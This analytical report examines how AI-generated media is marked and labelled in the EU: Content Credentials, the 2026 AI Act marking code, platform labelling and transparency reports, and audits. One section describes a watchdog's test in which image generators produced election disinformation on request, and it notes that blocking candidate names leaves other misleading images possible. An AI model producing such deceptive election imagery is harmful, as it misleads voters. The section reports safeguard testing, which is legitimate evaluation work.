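After Fujifilm joined Sony, Canon, Nikon and Leica in May 2024, Adobe (2024) wrote that more than 90 per cent of digital camera makers had committed to Content Credentials. This figure doesn't measure how many cameras could sign photos, and most cameras already in use would need an update to do so.

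Adobe has been more concrete about its own generators. Its *5–Year anniversary of the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2024) announced credentials for video features powered by Firefly, its family of generative models. These features included Text to Video and Generative Extend, which lengthens an existing clip. An extended clip can be mostly genuine, with only a few seconds of AI-generated footage. An edit history can show this, whereas a simple "made with AI" notice would not distinguish the clip from a complete fake.

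In its report on the 2024 elections, Adobe also described an accord that it and 19 other technology companies announced at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. The companies promised to work towards machine-readable marks on realistic AI-generated images, audio and video, and acknowledged that all such solutions had limitations. The reporting template has a space for the impact of each action, which Adobe left blank.

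### Testing the safeguards

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit organisation, tested image generators from Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney and Stability AI before the 2024 US presidential election. Its researchers asked for images that could support false claims about candidates or voting. The tools produced election disinformation in 41 per cent of cases, according to Sumability's *AI Image Generators Face Scrutiny Over Potential to Spread Election Disinformation*. Midjourney had the highest rate, at 65 per cent.

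Microsoft's Image Creator and OpenAI's ChatGPT Plus blocked the requests for images of candidates. This supports Microsoft's account of its restrictions on images of politicians. However, blocking a list of names does not prevent someone from making a fake photograph of ballots in a rubbish bin, which could also mislead voters.

The 41 per cent figure covers all four companies' tools and is not a failure rate for Microsoft alone. The test measured whether the tools refused requests, not whether they marked images, so it does not show whether the images had credentials. Midjourney said updates for the US election were coming, and Stability AI changed its policies to prohibit disinformation. The companies have since replaced their models several times, so the results are better evidence of how such safeguards fail than of how often they fail today.

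Regulators can demand data that outside researchers can't get. Before the 2024 European elections, the Commission used the DSA, not the Code, to send Microsoft a legally binding request for internal documents on Bing's generative AI. The Commission was concerned that Copilot and Image Creator could mislead voters. Windows Central's *Microsoft Bing is under the EU scrutiny again* reported the request.

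Microsoft points out that researchers can still run their own tests by entering prompts in Copilot Search, Image Creator and Video Creator and analysing the results. The company received no requests for data under the Code in the second half of 2025.

### The marking code of June 2026

The AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output but does not specify how. On 10 June 2026, the Commission published the marking code, a voluntary code that independent experts had drafted to fill this gap. Section 1 is for providers, and Section 2 covers visible labelling by those who use generative systems to publish deepfakes or certain texts.

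According to *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026), providers who sign Section 1 make four main commitments: to mark content in machine-readable form, offer a way to detect the marks, ensure that marking and detection work well, and document their compliance. The Act requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. Because no single technique meets all four requirements, the marking code favours a combination, such as signed metadata with a watermark.

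Signatories to the marking code must make their marks as hard to remove as they can and present detection results in a form that ordinary people understand, according to Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. They must also test their marking and detection before they put a system on the market, train the relevant staff and cooperate with the authorities. The code encourages them to offer users a button that adds a visible label.

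One weakness is the lack, as yet, of an agreed test for watermark robustness. Garina expects providers to use their own methods at first, so two companies could both call a watermark robust after testing it against very different edits.

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed, 103 of them for Section 1, according to the European Commission (2026). Section 1's signatories include Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Adobe and TikTok are on neither list. Adobe has long promoted provenance standards, so its absence is surprising, but the Act still applies to it. Providers who do not sign must prove compliance another way and may face closer scrutiny. Breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

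Article 50 started to apply on 2 August 2026. When Garina wrote in June, lawmakers were still considering a grace period until 2 December 2026 for providers whose systems were already on the market. That date has also passed, so the marking duty would now cover older generators even with the extension. Microsoft's newest report under the Code covers the second half of 2025, when marking was still voluntary.

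Commitment 15 is vaguer and much less demanding than the marking code. Its signatories agree to take the AI Act's transparency rules "into consideration" and describe their policies, whereas signatories to the marking code commit to working marks, detection tools and tests. The marking code also avoids the question of whether a toolmaker "disseminates" content, which was Microsoft's reason for declining Commitment 15 for Bing. Microsoft has now accepted its detailed commitments. Google has signed the marking code as a provider, although it never brought Gemini under the Code on Disinformation.

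However, the marking code does not replace the Code's public reports. The commitments Munch describes involve internal documentation and cooperation with authorities, not regularly published figures. Outsiders do gain access to detection tools. Researchers can generate their own images, screenshot or compress them, and use the tools to measure how many marks survive.

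## Labelling content where it spreads: TikTok, Meta, YouTube and LinkedIn

A platform can find AI-generated uploads by asking the uploader, looking for provenance data or a watermark, or running a classifier that estimates whether the content is AI-generated. But uploaders can lie, and classifiers make mistakes. TikTok, Meta, YouTube and LinkedIn combine these methods in different ways, and their reports under the Code differ even more than their labels do.

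### TikTok

TikTok users must disclose AI-generated or manipulated content that shows realistic scenes, such as people or events that look real but are not. In September 2023, three months after Jourová's call for labels, TikTok introduced a switch that adds the tag "Creator labelled as AI-generated". Users can also meet the requirement with a caption or sticker that includes a word such as "synthetic" or "altered", according to TikTok's report for July to December 2025.

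TikTok had difficulty deciding how much editing should trigger this duty, according to Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*. TikTok now considers an edit significant if it shows people doing or saying something they did not, or makes them hard to recognise.

TikTok itself adds another tag, "AI-generated", when someone uses its AI effects or uploads a file with Content Credentials. The user cannot remove this tag. TikTok also looks for AI content with detection models and keyword searches, and acts on tips from users, experts and fact-checkers.

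TikTok bans some AI content altogether, including misleading clips that imitate a news organisation, invent a crisis or show a public figure committing a crime, taking a political position or receiving an endorsement. The fake video of a candidate admitting to bribes would probably break this rule. TikTok also bans using the likeness of private adults without their permission. Its rule on minors is less clear, because one passage of the report describes a complete ban on using their likeness, while another describes a ban only when this creates a risk of sexualisation, bullying or loss of privacy.

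In the second half of 2025, TikTok counted about 32.5 million AI-tagged videos in the EU, roughly 190 for every video it removed under its policy on edited media and AI-generated content.

| Country | Tagged by creator | Tagged by TikTok | Creators' share of tags | Videos removed | Views of removed videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU total | 10,145,261 | 22,326,352 | 31% | 170,680 | 513.4 million |
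| Germany | 2,464,204 | 3,887,735 | 39% | 50,378 | 113.7 million |
| France | 2,059,058 | 2,665,168 | 44% | 28,565 | 145.7 million |
| Poland | 317,103 | 1,455,778 | 18% | 7,227 | 14.2 million |
| Romania | 387,039 | 1,826,466 | 17% | 10,458 | 6.6 million |
| Slovakia | 30,216 | 281,735 | 10% | 1,589 | 0.3 million |

TikTok lists all these figures under deceptive manipulated media, the Code's category for deepfakes, but most of the tagged videos are probably not deceptive. For example, TikTok also tags AI cartoons made with its own effects. The number of removals is a closer measure of deepfakes, although it includes misleading clips edited without AI.

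Creators added 44 per cent of the tags in France and 10 per cent in Slovakia. Slovak users may make more use of TikTok's own AI effects, which add a tag automatically, so the lower share does not prove that they ignore the disclosure rule more often.

TikTok also reports that it removed 92 per cent of the offending videos in the EU before anyone had watched them. The 513 million views therefore came from a small minority of videos, perhaps 14,000, which averaged about 36,000 views each. That average is rough because TikTok counts removals by where a video was posted and views by where the viewer was. In Liechtenstein, for example, it removed 484 videos and recorded no views.

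TikTok says that better automated detection increased removals and reduced the average audience per removed video, which it considers evidence of "an effective control strategy". But the average would also fall if TikTok removed more unwatched videos while popular fakes spread as widely as before. Separate figures for videos that people watched would show whether popular fakes reached fewer people.

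TikTok's report does not estimate how much deceptive media remains on the platform. Under the indicator for prevalence, TikTok gives ratios for fake accounts (2.46 per cent of monthly active users in the EU) and impersonation accounts (0.005 per cent), but not for manipulated media. The web version instead lists the number of automatically tagged videos there. TikTok also assessed how well its AI policies work and gave guidance to reduce "systemic error", but it did not publish an error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how many genuine videos it tagged by mistake.

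The report lists some uses of AI by organised campaigns separately, under covert influence operations, because TikTok removed the accounts for coordinated deception. One network of 14 accounts, run from Poland, used AI-generated personas to argue for leaving the EU and had 35,929 followers. Another network of 398 accounts, run from Thailand, used AI-generated content, often with animal characters, to promote Chinese dominance. Counting only manipulated media would miss both networks. This fits Logically's argument in the subgroup for looking at behaviour.

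TikTok does measure how users respond to its label for unverified claims. When EU users went to share a labelled video and saw a warning, 31 per cent did not share it. Some might have changed their minds without the warning, but the figure describes what users did. The report gives no equivalent figure for AI tags, so it does not show whether the 32.5 million tags changed what anyone believed or shared.

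### Meta

In May 2024, Meta began labelling a wider range of AI-generated video, audio and images. It added labels when it detected an industry-standard marker in an image or the uploader disclosed the use of AI, according to Meta's *Labeling AI content*. Meta requires users to disclose photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, but not still images, so the labelling of images depends mainly on markers.

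Meta's label first read "Made with AI". Photographers complained that it appeared on real photographs after minor retouching, because their editing software had recorded the use of an AI tool. In July 2024 Meta changed the wording to "AI info", explaining that the old label had not always matched people's expectations or given enough context. Later that year, according to its March 2025 report to the Commission, Meta changed the labels again to better reflect how much AI someone had used. It moved the label to the post's menu for content that was only edited with AI, and kept it visible on fully generated content.

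The changes were fairer to photographers, but they made the label less informative. Viewers cannot tell from "AI info" whether AI made an entire scene or removed a speck of dust. Moving the label to a menu also makes sense only if edits matter less than full generation, which is often untrue of deepfakes. Changing a politician's words in a genuine interview alters only a small part of the video, but that part misleads people.

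In July 2024 Meta also stopped removing videos for manipulation alone, though it still removes AI content that breaks other rules, such as those on voter interference. In the EU, independent fact-checkers can rate content as "Altered". According to Facebook's report for July to December 2025, Meta bans content with this rating from advertisements and looks for near-identical copies.

In the same half-year, Meta gradually introduced "AI info" labels for video advertisements. The label appears next to the word "Sponsored" or in the three-dot menu when an advertiser has created or significantly edited a video with Meta's own generative tools. It would not appear on a deepfake that an advertiser made with another company's generator.

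Meta's summary of its report for that half-year gives no count of AI labels. According to the summary, Meta removed over 11 million advertisements from Facebook and Instagram, including over 6 million for breaking the misinformation policy. Facebook's own report gives the same total for the European Economic Area (EEA), but only about 250,000 removals for harmful health misinformation, inauthentic behaviour and voter or census interference combined. The 6 million figure may reflect a broader definition of misinformation, but neither figure separates AI-generated advertisements from the rest.

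The country data in Facebook's report are also doubtful, because some countries have more removals under those three policies than in total. For Germany, the report lists over 23,000 removals under the three policies but over 21,000 in total. For Estonia, it lists over 2,700 and over 700. Meta may have assigned some totals to the wrong countries.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, has said that Meta's methods for identifying deepfakes are not robust enough. The board wants Meta to label AI content on a larger scale and make more use of C2PA, according to Weatherbed's *Meta's deepfake moderation isn't good enough, says Oversight Board*.

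### YouTube and LinkedIn

Since March 2024, YouTube has required creators to disclose realistic content that they generated or meaningfully altered. Clearly unrealistic animation and minor changes such as beauty filters are exempt. The disclosure label normally appears in the expanded description, where many viewers won't see it, but YouTube places a more prominent one on videos about sensitive topics such as health, news, elections and finance. YouTube can also add a label itself if a creator has not disclosed altered content that could mislead people.

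A YouTube removal figure may combine deepfakes with other violations because of the conditions Google attached to Commitment 14. TikTok has a separate count for edited and AI-generated media.

LinkedIn relies more on provenance data. It uses C2PA metadata to show users where an image or video came from, according to Partnership on AI's *How Microsoft and LinkedIn gave users detailed context about media*. LinkedIn's engineers had to choose which technical details would help viewers, and found that small changes in wording could affect how people interpreted them, as Meta's trouble with "Made with AI" shows.

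LinkedIn's rules also prohibit fake or altered media that shows people doing or saying things they did not, unless the user clearly discloses that it is fake or altered. LinkedIn declined Commitment 14, so it does not have to report how many such posts it finds.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

The companies count different things, and a large number can be a good or bad sign. If TikTok tags twice as many videos next year, its detection may have improved, or people may have uploaded twice as much AI content.

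| Platform | Figure | Period and area | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 32.5 million videos tagged as AI | July–December 2025, EU | Includes harmless content |
| TikTok | 170,680 videos removed | July–December 2025, EU | Includes edits made without AI |
| Meta | Over 6 million advertisements removed for misinformation | July–December 2025, EEA | AI content not separated |
| Meta | Over 170,000 advertisements removed for misinformation | January–June 2024, EU | AI content not separated |

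Even Meta's two figures are difficult to compare. Misinformation accounted for about 4 per cent of the advertisements it removed in the first half of 2024 and over 50 per cent of those it removed in the second half of 2025. An increase this large suggests that Meta changed its definition or counting method, especially as the narrower figure of 250,000 for the second half of 2025 is only about 2 per cent of the total.

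TikTok is easier to follow over time. Greer (2025), the company's policy director in Brussels, wrote in *TikTok's Sixth Disinformation Code Transparency Report* that its method had not changed from earlier reports. Comparing platforms fairly would still require the share of all AI-generated posts that each one labels, and no platform knows how many such posts it has missed.

### The 2024 European elections

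In September 2024, the platforms published reports on the June European Parliament elections, which also covered safeguards against using generative AI to create and spread disinformation. The European Commission's *Online platforms report on measures to protect European election integrity* (2024) presented the reports as a success for cooperation under the Code. Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation introduced by Commission proved successful* noted that there had been no massive disinformation campaigns during the elections.

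Much of the reported activity was preparation. Meta gave 23 national election authorities a dedicated channel for reporting content, and TikTok set up a "Mission Control Centre" to deal with election issues, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Google mentioned measures on AI-powered content. These steps may have helped, but they do not explain why no massive campaign appeared. Perhaps nobody attempted one, or other defences worked.

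In May and June 2024, AI Forensics collected images from official French party websites and party accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn. The sample covered the campaigns for the European elections and the French parliamentary elections that followed. In its report under the Code, AI Forensics named three parties that used AI-generated images to promote misleading narratives: Rassemblement National, Reconquête and Les Patriotes. It concluded that neither the parties nor the platforms adequately disclosed the use of AI.

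The report does not give the number of images or a labelling rate for each platform, so readers cannot tell which platform did worst. Some unlabelled images may also have complied with the platforms' rules, since Meta does not require users to disclose AI-generated photographs and TikTok requires disclosure only for realistic scenes. AI Forensics wants a stricter standard for politics that would require parties to label all AI-generated campaign material and platforms to flag it. Its evidence shows that a campaign can lack transparency even if it avoids fake videos of candidates.

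AI Forensics also studied political advertisements on Meta, which advertisers had to declare themselves. Meta's moderation caught less than 5 per cent of the undeclared ones. One pro-Russian campaign reached over 38 million users in France and Germany. The study did not test AI labels, and AI content sometimes has a technical mark that political advertisements lack. Still, it shows that a disclosure rule can fail badly when it relies on the people with the most to hide.

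### Misleading AI content without labels

Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, measured the problem without relying on the platforms' own counts. It sampled posts in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain on topics such as health, politics and climate, according to Digital Watch's *TikTok disinformation study raises concerns over AI content and EU regulation*. It then checked how many of the misleading posts were AI-generated and whether those were labelled.

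Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) found that AI-generated content made up 24 per cent of the misinformation and disinformation it identified on TikTok and 19 per cent on YouTube. More than 83 per cent of that AI content had no label, according to a summary by the Social Science Research Council. If that rate holds for TikTok, about one in five of the misleading posts found there was AI-generated and unlabelled.

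Health was the most common subject, accounting for 57 per cent of AI-generated misinformation on TikTok and 61 per cent on YouTube. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* describes a growing number of videos that impersonate real doctors or feature invented ones. The finding is particularly awkward for YouTube, which promises a more prominent label on topics including health.

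These results are consistent with TikTok's 32.5 million tags, because TikTok counts labels on all kinds of AI content, while Science Feedback examined only misleading posts. Someone who sells a false cure through an invented doctor has more reason to hide the use of AI than someone who makes a harmless cartoon. A platform could therefore label most AI content and still miss most of the misleading posts, where labels matter.

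The 83 per cent is only a rough measure of how often the platforms' rules failed. Some of the unlabelled posts may have been too unrealistic or too lightly edited to require disclosure. Researchers can also only count AI content they recognise, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes, and the four countries do not represent the whole EU. Still, the result is better evidence about deceptive content than any platform's total number of labels.

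### Compliance reviews and audits

Nine independent academics analysed the first reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter submitted under the 2022 Code. They judged 55 per cent of the answers to qualitative questions to be missing or incomplete because the companies had given irrelevant or unclear information, according to The Journal's *Major internet companies not doing enough to combat misinformation, report finds*. This percentage measures the quality of the answers, not of the safeguards, since a company could describe a good labelling system badly or a poor one well.

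The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, later tried to assess what the companies had done. Its *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) covers seven services from January to June 2024. EDMO compared the companies' reports with its own checks and surveyed experts. Desmarais (2025) reported in *Big Tech isn't doing enough to fight disinformation, EDMO says* that EDMO concluded Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok were not doing enough.

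EDMO examined eight commitments on users, researchers and fact-checkers, such as the one on media literacy. It did not examine Commitments 14 and 15, so its verdict should not be taken as a rating of deepfake labels. EDMO's French hub has since published DE FACTO's *First annual report on compliance with the code of good practice*, which covers September 2024 to June 2025.

The European Commission noted in March 2026 that the reports for the second half of 2025 are the first from the period in which audits apply. For Commitment 14, an auditor can compare TikTok's removal figures with its internal records and ask why it gave no prevalence estimate for manipulated media. For Commitment 15, TikTok listed its continued participation in the Munich accord on the 2024 elections among its new steps in late 2025. An auditor could confirm that TikTok had joined the accord, but this would not show whether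 its labels work.
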